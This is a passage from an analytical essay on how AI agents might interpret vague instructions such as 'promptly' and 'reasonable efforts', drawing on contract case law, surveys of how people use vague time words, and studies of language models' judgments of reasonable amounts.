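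*Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), a later English case, dealt with how much a party must give up. An airport had promised its best endeavours to promote an airline's low-cost services. It handled the airline's early and late flights for several years, then refused them because staying open outside normal hours was losing it money. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the refusal was a breach. Flights at those hours were essential to the airline's business, so the airport could not refuse them simply to avoid a loss. The result is harsher than in *Falstaff*, where the duty was to explore steps that would not cause substantial losses. It suggests that the cost a party must bear depends heavily on what the promise was for.

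In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that reasonable endeavours did not require a party to accept something other than what the contract promised. The shipping contract excused a party from performing if certain events prevented it and reasonable endeavours could not overcome them. RTI had to pay MUR in US dollars, but American sanctions on RTI's parent company could have delayed the payments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the conversion cost, and the court held that MUR was entitled to refuse. By analogy, an instruction to do everything possible to get a part before the 20th does not allow an agent to order a different part.

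### Whose usual effort counts

To decide whether a party's efforts were reasonable, a court needs a benchmark, which can be inward-facing (the party's own usual practice) or outward-facing (what similar firms do). In a 2007 California case that Thau cites, each side proposed a different one for the jury. One side defined "commercially reasonable efforts" by commonly accepted commercial practices, while the other, Bolt, defined the phrase as roughly the effort a party had put into similar tasks for others.

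Mondaq's *Best Efforts and Endeavours* quotes the court's requirement in *Bloor* that Falstaff act to the extent of its "own total capabilities", or at least as well as an average prudent company in a comparable position. To work out how much Falstaff owed, the trial judge compared Ballantine with Rheingold and Schaefer, two other cheap beers sold mainly in the northeast. The appeals court admitted that this comparison might overcompensate the other side, since Falstaff did not necessarily have to do everything that those brewers did.

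The choice of standard is especially important in an earn-out, where the buyer of a business pays the sellers more if the business later reaches agreed targets. The buyer decides how hard to work towards the targets and saves money if the business misses them. In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, which Morris James' *Chancery Declines to Dismiss Claim* summarises, the buyer, a drug company, had to use commercially reasonable efforts to develop a product. The contract defined these as the efforts of a company with "substantially the same resources and expertise", with due regard to the cost of the work. The sellers alleged that the buyer had given up while similar companies were still pursuing the same goal, and in 2018 the Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed. After a trial, it ruled for the buyer in 2024. So similar companies' continued work can support a claim without proving that the buyer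 was unreasonable to stop.

The sellers' side can also win under an outward-facing definition. Taft describes *Wellstat Therapeutics*, in which a distributor had to market a drug with the efforts that specialty pharmaceutical companies typically devote to their own comparable products. The Court of Chancery held in 2017 that the distributor had not done so.

Comparing a company's conduct with its own past practice is easier, because its records show what it normally does, but this holds a careless company only to its own low standard. Micheletti and Atkins note that a company promising to run its business in the ordinary way might expect a court to look at how it had actually run it. In *Akorn*, the judge instead asked what a "generic pharmaceutical company" would have done. This prevented Akorn from using its own bad habits as a defence, but it also meant the judge had to decide what that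 imaginary company was like.

If effort is measured against an agent's own usual practice, an agent that usually stops at the first plausible web page meets the standard by doing so again. That practice may also change whenever a developer replaces the underlying model, even if the manager hasn't asked for more or less work. Measuring the agent against others avoids both problems, but someone still has to choose which others to compare it with.

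### Applying the doctrine to a delegated task

The Court of Chancery's test in *Hexion* can serve as a fairly practical rule for an agent. Hexion had to take any step that was both commercially reasonable and likely to improve the chance of getting the financing. In the supplier task, a second email takes almost no effort and may get an answer a day sooner, so an agent told to make reasonable efforts should normally send it. Paying $500 for access to a shipping database to check on an $80 part would fail the test, unless a production line depended on the part.

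A duty to try does not require a party to put the task ahead of everything else. Taft describes a case in which two companies agreed to "reasonably cooperate" to launch a project as soon as was reasonably practical, and the court held that neither had to make it "its top priority". In another case, a buyer argued that its duty to use reasonable best efforts must have ended when the sale closed, because otherwise it might last forever. The court replied that such a duty "is not limitless in time" but that its length was a question of fact. An agent can likewise stop when the remaining steps are unlikely to change the answer or would take more effort than the answer is worth.

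A spending limit can be mistaken for a measure of the effort expected. A reader asked Adams about a duty to make reasonable efforts, costing no more than €100,000, to keep goods dry. Adams answered that the cap should in theory make no difference until the party had spent that much, but that a court might take it as a sign of how much effort the parties expected. An agent could make a similar mistake with its token budget. If an engineer sets a limit of a million tokens for every task, the limit is very weak evidence of how much work this manager wants on this enquiry.

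Under an efforts clause, courts judge a party's conduct as well as the outcome. An agent that wrote to the right person and followed up has made a reasonable effort even if it never got a reply, while one that did nothing has not, even if the supplier happened to volunteer the date. In *Chordia v. Lee*, which Vivona describes in *Delaware Chancery Court Examines 'Reasonable Efforts' in Chordia Decision*, the court also considered whether the party had reasonable grounds for what it did and whether it tried to resolve problems with the people to whom it owed the effort. Alphonso, a company, had promised reasonable efforts to protect some shareholders' right to appoint directors, a right that lasted only while at least one of those shareholders worked there. Its interim chief executive fired the last two who did, without discussing it with them. The court held that this was a breach, partly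 because Alphonso had many less drastic options, such as asking the two to appoint new directors.

The comparison with contracts is weakest on cost. Falstaff and Hexion had their own money at stake, and the law allowed them to protect some of it. In *Akorn*, the Court of Chancery described acting for another's benefit as "a fiduciary standard, not a contractual one", meaning the standard for someone, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first. An agent handling the manager's enquiry has no business of its own to favour. It should still limit the money and attention it uses, but mainly because they are the manager's. The company that runs the agent may be more like Falstaff. If it charges a flat monthly fee and pays for the computing itself, it earns more when the agent does less.

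Efforts clauses also set a minimum, and no party in these cases complained that the other side had made too much effort. The case law therefore gives little help with an instruction that sets a maximum, such as "Don't spend too long on it", when an agent runs fifty searches and the manager wanted three.

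## What people mean by these words, and whose pace counts

Judges interpret time and effort terms one dispute at a time, usually long after the event. Psychologists and linguists have instead asked ordinary speakers for numbers and ratings. Most of their questions concern "reasonable" amounts or words about the past, such as "recently", and nobody appears to have asked people how long an AI agent has when it is told "promptly" or "don't spend too long". The surveys are still useful for the manager's request because they show how much the answers depend on the task, the speaker, and whether the person answering makes requests or receives them.

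### Between the average and the ideal

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether "reasonable" refers to what people usually do or to what they ought to do. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested how ordinary people use the word. In the largest of three experiments, 217 people recruited online gave figures for 13 quantities, such as the interest rate on a loan. Some estimated the average amount, some the ideal amount and some the reasonable amount. The rest gave the "legally reasonable" amount after reading a passage that asked them to imagine serving on a jury. Six of the quantities were lengths of time, and these were the mean answers:

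| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to accept a business contract with no deadline | 14.7 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Weeks to return a product bought online | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Hours to reflect on a risky business proposition | 17.8 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 33.3 |
| Weeks a building project runs late | 13.6 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
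| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 |

For 11 of the 13 quantities, the mean reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal. The exceptions were the hours of reflection and the share of profits that a carmaker spends on extra safety features. The reasonable amount was slightly past the ideal in one case and well past it in the other. In Tobia's two smaller experiments, the same pattern held for 17 of 20 everyday quantities, or 18 when participants imagined a legal setting.

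A "reasonable" time can be shorter or longer than average. People thought a reasonable person would accept a contract sooner than average but would spend about twice the average time thinking over a risky proposition. The weight people give to the average and the ideal also varies. In the everyday set, people put the average wait for telephone customer service at 15 minutes, the ideal at about 6 and the reasonable wait at about 8, close to the ideal. For a doctor running late, the figures were 18, 4 and 13 minutes, so the reasonable delay was closer to the average. An agent that used the midpoint between average and ideal would set too long a time for the phone call and too short a time for the doctor.

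Tobia concludes that "reasonable" is partly about what is common and partly about what is good. The evidence is stronger in the legal setting than in the non-legal one, which is closer to a manager's instruction. In the largest experiment, the data on non-legal "reasonable" amounts supported a statistical model using both the average and the ideal only about twice as strongly as one using the ideal alone. Tobia also chose quantities where the average and the ideal seemed likely to differ, and compared the means of separate groups, so the results do not show that each person settles on a figure in between.

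Later work points the same way. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, reviews recent studies and finds that they count against the idea that people judge reasonableness by an intuitive cost-benefit analysis. So an agent that keeps searching until the next search would cost more than it is worth may be acting sensibly, but it is not doing quite what most people mean by a reasonable effort. It should also consider how much work people usually put into such an enquiry. (Tobia's 13 questions have since had a second use, when Patel and colleagues put them to language models.)

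### How the task sets the scale

Someone who has "just" smoked a cigarette probably finished it minutes ago, while someone who has "just" married may have done so weeks ago. *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* (van Jaarsveld and Schreuder, 1985) reports two experiments on this effect for words such as "soon", "recent" and "just". People estimated the length of time that a sentence implied, and gave longer estimates for activities that normally happen rarely or last a long time. If "promptly" works the same way, a prompt answer to a routine stock query should come sooner than a prompt report on whether to change suppliers.

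Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a survey, reported in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*. Native English speakers read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, and rated how well the sentence "Tom had his birthday recently" described it. The survey covered six events, from brushing teeth to getting married, and four expressions: "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". For each event, 100 people rated all four expressions at seven distances in time, which gave 16,800 ratings.

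The model has one part for the event and another for the word. The event part turns the time elapsed, t, into a position x on a scale that starts at 0.5 for the present moment and approaches 1 for the distant past:

x = Φ(t / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, meaning the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and s is a time scale that belongs to the event. The fitted scale is about 16 hours for brushing teeth, 7 months for a birthday and 4.4 years for a marriage. The word part then gives a rating between 0 and 1, depending on how close x is to the word's own preferred position m, with a tolerance w:

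rating = exp(−½ ((x − m) / w)²)

For "recently", m is 0.45 and w is 0.09 whatever the event, and only the event's time scale changes. After a month, a marriage has moved only to 0.507 on the scale, and the model's rating for "recently" is about 0.82. A birthday has moved to 0.555, for a rating of about 0.50. Brushing teeth has moved almost to 1, and the rating is close to zero.

Kenneweg and colleagues compared their two-part model with a baseline that fits a separate curve to every pair of word and event. Both had an average error of 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the two-part model needed 10 fitted functions instead of 24, and adding a seventh event would take one more function instead of four. Some of the error is unavoidable because the models were compared with individual ratings, and no single curve can match people who disagree.

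With such a model for AI agents, researchers could measure "promptly" once and each type of task once, without surveying every combination. Nobody has shown that this works for instructions. All four expressions describe the past, and people may use words about the future differently when making a request. A new task would also need its own survey data, as new events do in the original model.

The same group built *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025), a test for language models based on similar ratings. Models get lists of household events with dates and times, then answer questions such as "Did Tom eat risotto in the kitchen a long time ago?" Such questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers ran seven surveys, each asking 50 native speakers how well each expression fits each kind of event after different lengths of time. The median rating determines how much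 credit a model's answer earns.

In the paper's worked example, Tom ate risotto two hours ago and also a week ago. The survey ratings for "a long time ago" are 0 for the first meal and 0.75 for the second. The chance that at least one meal fits is 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75, so a model scores 0.75 for answering "yes" and 0.25 for answering "no". Even a perfect judge of English could therefore not score 100%. The formula also treats separate events as independent. Two meals at almost the same time, each rated 0.5, would together count as 0.75, although a speaker who thinks one was not long ago will surely think the same of the other. The four models tested, which included GPT-4 and are now old, scored 26% to 45% on vague questions and 75% to 92% on questions with explicit dates.

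### A threshold model of "promptly"

Scoring an agent's delay in this way would require a curve that shows how many people accept each delay as prompt. No survey has supplied one, but a simple model gives an idea of its shape. Suppose that each person has a private limit on how long a prompt answer can take and accepts any delay up to that limit. Suppose also that the logarithms of these limits follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of people who accept a delay d is then

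share = 1 − Φ((ln d − μ) / σ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Using logarithms means that the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from one day to two, which seems closer to how people think about waiting than counting every hour equally. The task determines μ, and σ reflects how much people disagree.

In an invented example for the supplier enquiry, the median limit is 2 hours, so μ is ln 2, or about 0.69, and σ is 0.8. For a delay of one hour, (0 − 0.69) / 0.8 is about −0.87, so about 81% of people would call the answer prompt. Half would accept 2 hours, because that is the median. For 6 hours the result is about 1.37, and only about 8.5% would accept the delay. If the question were routine and the median limit were 24 hours, about 96% would accept a 6-hour delay.

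An agent can also use the formula in reverse to find a time limit. To satisfy nine in ten people in the first case, it should answer within about 43 minutes, well under the median limit of 2 hours. The formula also helps with the paradox of the heap, because each extra search lowers the share of people satisfied by a small but definite amount. The agent can stop when the share falls to a level someone chose beforehand, even though no single search makes the wait too long.

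The model fits "promptly" better than "don't spend too long" because it assumes that a shorter delay never hurts. An agent that spends only ten seconds on the enquiry and misses the supplier's holiday notice has done too little. People also accept more work when the answer matters more, so an effort limit would need a lower bound as well as an upper one.

The agent needs to know this manager's limit, which may differ from other people's. In *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, Cao and Schuster found that people learn such individual differences quickly. They first showed British participants a man in an airport queue next to a sign that gave the waiting time, and asked what he would probably say. "I'll be here for a bit" was most popular at 15 minutes and "for a while" at 60, and the two were about equally popular at 30. When the picture instead showed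 a woman setting a timer before lying down, "for a bit" remained fairly popular up to an hour.

In a second experiment, 60 new participants heard the man in the queue speak before making any predictions. Half heard him call a 30-minute wait "a bit" five times, and the other half heard him call it "a while". Each group then expected him to keep using the word that way. Cao and Schuster note that the first group also saw longer waits on average, which could also explain the results. Still, an agent could probably learn in a similar way. If the manager has described several half-day answers as "prompt", the agent can raise its estimate of the limit and be more confident in it.

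### Senders and receivers

People who send a request and people who receive it disagree about how urgent it is. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) reports eight experiments with 4,004 participants, mostly about non-urgent work emails that arrive in the evening or at the weekend. Some participants imagined or remembered sending such an email, and others receiving one. All rated, from 1 to 7, how much the sender expected, wanted and needed an immediate reply.

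Receivers consistently thought that senders wanted a faster reply than senders said they did. Among public-sector employees in Spain who recalled real emails, receivers' ratings averaged 3.64 and senders' 2.63. When participants imagined an evening email, the averages were 4.01 and 3.19. Another experiment described some weekend emails as urgent. This raised the average rating across both groups from 3.72 to 5.45 but did not significantly change the gap. Giurge and Bohns attribute the gap to egocentrism, the tendency to judge a situation from one's own position. Receivers worry that a slow reply will make them look less committed, while senders mostly think about the content of the email.

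This survey is the closest to the supplier task because the emails contained real requests between colleagues. But the ratings don't convert into hours, so they can't show whether receivers overestimate the urgency by ten minutes or by a day. An agent also has no career to protect, though it might still read too much urgency into a request if it learned from the behaviour of people who hurried to reply. Basing its target on a survey of how fast people think *they* should respond could make that target too early. Asking people who give instructions is a better way to find out what managers mean by "promptly".

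In Giurge and Bohns's last experiment, a brief note from the sender about when a reply was needed lowered receivers' estimates of how quickly they were expected to answer non-urgent emails outside working hours. The manager could add a similar note, such as "this afternoon is fine". Without one, the agent has little information about timing, and "as soon as possible" doesn't add much. In a 2018 survey of American internet users, reported in the Center for the Digital Future's *Web Insight*, 32% said that people should reply to online messages as soon as possible, 27% allowed one day, 12% allowed two or three days, and 18% said whenever one gets around to it. Because "as soon as possible" was itself one of the answers, we can't tell how long those people had in mind, and no survey seems to have put a number on the phrase.

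### Whose pace counts

The surveys asked about people's activities, which tend to have a familiar length, but a task given to an AI agent can have two, one for a person and one for an agent. Suppose a human buyer would need four hours for the supplier enquiry, similar agents usually take five minutes, and this agent has been working for forty minutes. It has used a sixth of the buyer's time but eight times the usual time for an agent. Whether it has spent too long depends on which comparison the manager has in mind, if the manager cares about either.

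Human pace is a familiar benchmark, since a manager who has never used an agent for this task knows only how long a buyer takes. It also doesn't change when a developer releases a faster model. And much of the enquiry moves at human speed, because someone in the supplier's sales office has to read the email and check the schedule. It would be unreasonable for an agent to chase that person after three minutes just because the agent could have answered in three seconds.

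But the time a person would take is a poor limit on the agent's own work. An agent that runs fifty searches every two minutes would run 6,000 in the buyer's four hours. A manager who says "don't spend too long" is unlikely to expect that much work or the bill for it.

Measuring by the agent's pace takes account of what the technology can do. Justice Scalia reasoned similarly about helicopters and telephones. People who use agents every day will probably come to expect answers in minutes, just as people used to email no longer think a week is quick for news. The agent can also use its usual pace to notice problems. If a five-minute job has taken forty minutes, the agent should check whether it is stuck on a broken web page or repeating the same search.

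It is difficult to decide which agent's pace to use. As with efforts clauses, an agent measured only against its own habits can always be slow without ever counting as late. Comparing it with other agents is fairer, but the manager may not know how fast they are, and their speed will change with every new generation of models. The agent would also have to predict its own running time, which is a separate skill from understanding the instruction.

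The remaining option is to ignore both speeds and measure how long the manager waits and how much money the manager spends. This fits the likely reason for the instruction. A manager on the phone to an impatient customer may find five minutes too long, while one in a two-hour meeting loses nothing if the agent takes forty minutes. Courts likewise give great weight to purpose when they judge whether notice of a defect came in time.

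This measure is harder for the agent to apply, because the agent often cannot see the manager's calendar or the price of its own work. A shorter wait can also cost more money in total, as when ten copies of a model work in parallel. If the manager's company pays a flat monthly fee, extra work costs the manager nothing.

The best reading probably uses each measure for a different part of the job. "Promptly" should refer to the manager's wait, and "don't spend too long" mainly to the manager's money and attention. Human pace is the right guide to how long the supplier's staff need to reply, and a departure from the agent's usual pace can show that something has gone wrong. This reading is meant to serve the manager, but people may not use the words that way. If Tobia's pattern holds here, they might base the average time on human buyers and the ideal time on what machines can do, and call something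 in between reasonable.

A fairly small survey could test whether people judge an AI agent by its own pace. Researchers could describe the same enquiry, with the same waiting time and cost, to two groups, telling one that a human buyer did the work and the other that an AI agent did. If both groups set the same limit for "too long", that would suggest that people care about the wait and the bill. If people allowed the agent less time, they would be judging it at least partly by its own pace.

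## How language models turn vague words into amounts

Nobody appears to have measured how much time or work language models take "promptly", "soon" or "reasonable efforts" to mean. But researchers have asked models what lengths of time are reasonable, had a model act on words such as "slightly", and tested whether models weigh the facts of a case as people do.

### Reasonable times, according to people and models

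Patel and colleagues asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, including the 13 from Tobia's survey. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models gave only the reasonable amount. Six developers released these models in 2024 and 2025, and each model answered every question 20 times, with no memory of its earlier answers.

None of the questions has a correct answer, so the researchers used three statistical tests to compare the distribution of model answers with that of human answers. The Brown–Forsythe test shows whether answers vary more in one group than in the other, by measuring how far they lie from their own group's median. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test picks up any kind of difference between the distributions. For every possible amount, it compares the share of human answers at or below that amount with the share of model answers,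 and reports the largest gap. The Brunner–Munzel test estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer is larger than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. The result is 50% if neither group tends to give larger answers.

The models differed significantly from people on 20 questions in the Brown–Forsythe test, 23 in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and 19 in the Brunner–Munzel test. Each question had more than 200 human answers and usually about 500 model answers, so even a modest difference could be significant. The size of the differences is more informative than these counts. This table gives the results for seven of the questions about time. The "typical distance" is the median distance between an answer and its group's median.

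| Quantity | Typical distance, people | Typical distance, models | Largest gap between the groups | Chance that a model's answer is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to accept a business contract | 3 | 2 | 22 points | 51% |
| Weeks to return a product | 2 | 1 | 19 points | 41% |
| Hours to reflect on a risky proposition | 21 | 24 | 23 points | 55% |
| Weeks a building project runs late | 2 | 0.5 | 14 points | 52% |
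| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | Not given | 0 | 44 points | 32% |
| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 3 | 0 | 35 points | 66% |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 4 | 4 | 49 points | 79% |

For contracts and building delays, a model's answer was about equally likely to be longer or shorter than a person's. For a traffic stop, the models' median was 15 minutes and people's was 12. The biggest disagreement in the table was over the wait before a trial, where the models' median was 12 weeks and people's was 6. A reading twice as long as people expect might do little harm in a routine supplier enquiry, but it could do serious harm if the manager has to order from another firm within the hour.

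### The narrow spread of model answers

Models often agreed with one another much more than people did. Patel and colleagues report the typical distance between answers for 22 of the 25 quantities. The models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 of these, equally spread on four and further apart on five. For a landlord's notice, nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours.

Patel and colleagues say that on such questions the models treat a standard like a rule. This may be because the models were recalling a figure common in leases and statutes. That figure would be a good default for a routine repair, but too long if water is coming through the ceiling. The experiment can't show whether the models would have changed their answer for a leak, because none of its questions described the circumstances.

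*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a legal case with varied circumstances, which other researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger sued a driver after a car accident, and the judge had to decide which of two states' laws applied. In some versions, a rule settled the question: the judge had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, the judge had to apply a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took this to be the state where both people lived.

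GPT-5 gave the designers' answer every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Posner and Saran point out that some judges may have been using the discretion that a standard allows, so they weren't necessarily wrong to depart from that answer. The experiment shows that a model can apply a standard as mechanically as a rule. It is weaker evidence of how a model would interpret "promptly", because the legal materials pointed to one answer and a manager's request usually doesn't.

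Research on vague words for quantities has also found narrow spreads. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when people said what proportion "many" implies, the middle half of their answers spanned 30 points. For models trained to follow instructions, the middle half spanned 20. The ranges for models that reason before answering were less predictable and tended to be either much wider or much narrower than people's.

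In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, but they worry that a few models now make this choice for a great many people, who tend to treat the output as final and have no procedure for challenging it.

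A manager may well prefer an agent that picks the same time in the same situation. The narrow spread in its choices is more harmful if the agent gives every manager the same time, regardless of what they need it for.

It would also mislead a developer who used model answers in place of a reference distribution, the spread of answers that a defined group of people gives. In the earlier invented example, where the median limit for a prompt answer was 2 hours, an agent had to answer within 43 minutes to satisfy nine people in ten. If the developer used model answers that were only a quarter as spread out (σ of 0.2 instead of 0.8), the target would rise to 93 minutes, which would satisfy only about 63% of people.

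### Leaning toward institutions

On several questions, the models' answers favored governments and companies more than people's answers did. Besides longer traffic stops and waits for trial, the models' answers allowed the government to detain an immigrant for a median of 90 days before removal, compared with 10 for people. They also allowed employers to bar former staff from working for competitors for 12 months, compared with 6, and put the share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features at 5%, compared with 15%.

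Patel and colleagues did not design the questions to detect such a lean, and they describe the result as preliminary. The result may partly reflect the models' training data. US immigration law generally sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, so the models' answers may be based on that rule. Their 12 weeks before trial is also below the average wait of about 17 weeks that people estimated in Tobia's survey. A model trained on many texts about slow courts might treat a long wait as more normal than a member of the public does.

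Both explanations would cause trouble for an agent. If it treats slow replies from institutions as reasonable, it may wait two days for a supplier's sales office to reply when the manager would have called after two hours. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

The models' answers also resembled those of some groups slightly more than others. Patel and colleagues compared each group's 25 typical answers with the models', using a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern. The models' answers were closer to those of men than women, white people than non-white people, people aged 45 or over than younger people, and graduates than people without a bachelor's degree. The largest difference was between graduates, at 0.706, and people without a bachelor's degree, at 0.687.

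This pattern probably matters little for judgments about time. The researchers compared the human groups with each other and found significant differences on only three questions, about lawyers' fees, loan interest and the price of a permit to demonstrate. The human sample was also about 73% white, so it is weaker evidence about other groups.

### What the surrounding facts add

Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without reasoning, and the questions gave no information about the parties or what was at stake. This kept the comparison with people simple, but courts have long insisted that what counts as a reasonable time depends on the circumstances. An agent working on the supplier enquiry can read the order record and the manager's earlier messages before it decides how long to wait.

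Language models can often infer a missing contract term from the surrounding text. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed one negotiated term from real contracts and asked ordinary people, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, which is twice the rate expected by chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. The models did worse without the contract, and their predictions changed when the researchers rewrote its other terms.

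Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, which was still better than any group of people did. An agent that reads a company's records may similarly guess well what most managers would want but do less well with a manager who has unusual habits.

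The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found this when it tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal terms, and some models agreed with people only under certain phrasings. Patel and colleagues used one wording for each question, so their exact medians might change with another, even if the general pattern holds.

### Acting on "slightly" and "drastically"

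Tabach studied what happens when a model has to act on a vague word. In a simulated workplace, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to call a tool that set the percentage of time for each of three tasks. Ten words took the place of "slightly" in turn. Tabach ranked them from weak to strong:

- "slightly" and "marginally"
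- "somewhat" and "mildly"
- "moderately"
- "considerably" and "substantially"
- "significantly"
- "drastically" and "dramatically"

The experiment had 6,620 runs. Half used a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time, and half used one that allows more variation. The results below are from the runs with less variation, and the other runs showed much the same patterns.

When the instruction didn't mention how much time architects already spent on innovation, the ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to exactly 50% in every run. "Moderately" had a median of 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated it as a call for restraint. The stronger words had medians of 60%, 65% or 70%.

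It is unclear how much of this was due to the model, because it had no starting figure and nobody can work out "slightly more" without one. Tabach also didn't test an instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may be this model's default for any request for more of something.

In most runs, the instruction gave the starting share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. In those runs, the starting share explained about 78% of the variation in the model's choices, and the vague word explained about 8%. These two figures come from separate analyses, so they aren't parts of one total. But when the starting share was 25% or less, the word explained about 65% of the variation and the starting share about 13%. When it was between 32% and 75%, the starting share explained 88% and the word less than 7%.

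It can be reasonable for an agent to take the starting point into account. If it normally waits an hour before following up with a supplier, "wait slightly longer" probably means a few more minutes. If it normally waits two weeks, the same words could mean another day. People also make smaller increases when there is less room to increase. Some of the effect in Tabach's experiment is arithmetic, because the main measure was the final share, not the size of the increase, and any increase from 75% has to end between 75% and 100%.

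The result at 75% is harder to defend because all ten words led to a median of 80%, even though 25 points were left before 100%. A person who distinguished between "slightly" and "drastically" could have chosen 77% for one and 90% for the other. If an agent treated waiting times this way, the manager could reword a request and get the same delay.

When the share started at 89%, the model sometimes replied in text instead of calling the tool, usually saying that the shares had to add up to 100%. It never called the tool for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", and did so in only one of 30 runs for "dramatically". With "drastically" it called the tool in 28 of 30 runs, raising the share to a median of about 91%. With the weaker words it always made a small increase.

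Declining can be sensible when an instruction is impossible to carry out, and telling the user why is better than silently making a token change. But "drastically" and "dramatically" mean nearly the same thing, and a manager could not know that one leads to action and the other to an explanation.

Tabach tested one small model on one kind of task, using only requests for increases. Tabach decided how to rank the words, and no people did the same task for comparison. People, too, might treat "slightly" and "marginally" alike, so the experiment can't show that the model understood the words worse than people do.

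Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, what probability from 0 to 100 each of 11 expressions, such as "possible", conveys. They compared the answers with figures pooled from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and matched them closely at "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the rest. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people.

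So Haiku can rank at least some vague words correctly when asked about them directly. This makes a general inability to handle vague words a less likely explanation for its lumping "slightly" and "somewhat" together, but the words and tasks are too different to be sure.

Petridis and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent between runs, but increased the differences between models. An agent that reasons before choosing a waiting time may therefore choose similar times on each run without getting closer to what people mean.

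### Knowing what matters, and how much

An agent also has to know which facts should lengthen or shorten a time limit. Arbel (2025) tested something similar in *The Generative Reasonable Person* by repeating three published experiments with language models in place of people. The models played people of various ages, backgrounds and political views, and gave their ratings in separate sessions so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Arbel mainly checked whether a change in the facts moved the models' ratings in the same direction as people's.

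In the experiment on negligence, someone failed to take a safety precaution and an accident followed. People judged this 4.98 points more harshly on a 21-point scale if 90% of others took the precaution than if only 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap or expensive made a difference of only 1.11 points, which could have been due to chance. Common practice also affected the models' judgments more than cost did, but both effects were larger than in people. The effect of common practice was 9.71 points, about twice the human effect, and the effect of cost was 4.41 points, about four times the human estimate.

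Arbel suggests that the models may have picked up the emphasis on cost from legal writing, or that people do care about cost and the original experiment was too small to show it. A model that gives cost too much weight might stop searching earlier than people would consider reasonable.

In the experiment on consent, a customer bought something only to earn reward points. The shop assistant lied either about what the item was or about whether it earned points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet thought the customer had consented more when told that lie. Seven of the eight models rated the lie about points as mattering more, and seven rated consent higher for that lie.

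The models matched the size of people's ratings much less accurately. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated consent at 4.72 after the lie about points and 3.68 after the lie about the item. The models' averages were 2.42 and 2.08, which are far lower and closer together.

The last experiment involved a company that promised there was no fee, then hid one in the small print. All eight models rated a court as fairly likely to enforce the fee. They gave lower ratings to how clearly the customer had consented to it, and the lowest to how fair it was. Ordinary people had put the three in the same order.

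Arbel concludes that models can identify which facts influence people's judgments more reliably than they can estimate how much each fact matters. The legal tests for a reasonable time also list factors without assigning them weights. An agent will probably recognise that a stopped production line makes the supplier enquiry more urgent, but it may shorten its waiting time from a day to ten minutes when the manager would have been content with two hours.

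These results call for caution for two reasons. The original experiments were published in 2020 and 2021, so the models may have read about them during training. Arbel acknowledges this possibility, and separate sessions don't rule it out, because they stop a model from comparing its own answers but don't remove what it learned in training. Agreement among eight models is also weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent people, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

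### Stating an amount and acting on it

Patel et al. and Arbel collected answers to questions, while Tabach recorded actions. None of them checked whether a model that states a reasonable amount also acts on it. For example, an agent might say that a buyer should wait four hours before sending a second email, then send one itself after ten minutes.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures the gap between a model's moral judgments and its actions. The model first judges which action is right as an observer, then has to act in the same situation itself. Researchers could compare a model's stated and actual waiting times in the same way.

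The gap between what a model states and what it does may depend on how long after the statement it acts. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) looked at models that stated a conclusion and acted on it in the same response. When two of the models marked their decision with an explicit tag, their actions contradicted it only 0.7% and 1.8% of the time. Earlier methods, which tried to extract the decision from ordinary sentences, had overstated the problem about tenfold. So an agent that decides to email the supplier now will probably do it. A decision to stop after an hour is harder to carry out, because the agent has to keep to it over many later steps.

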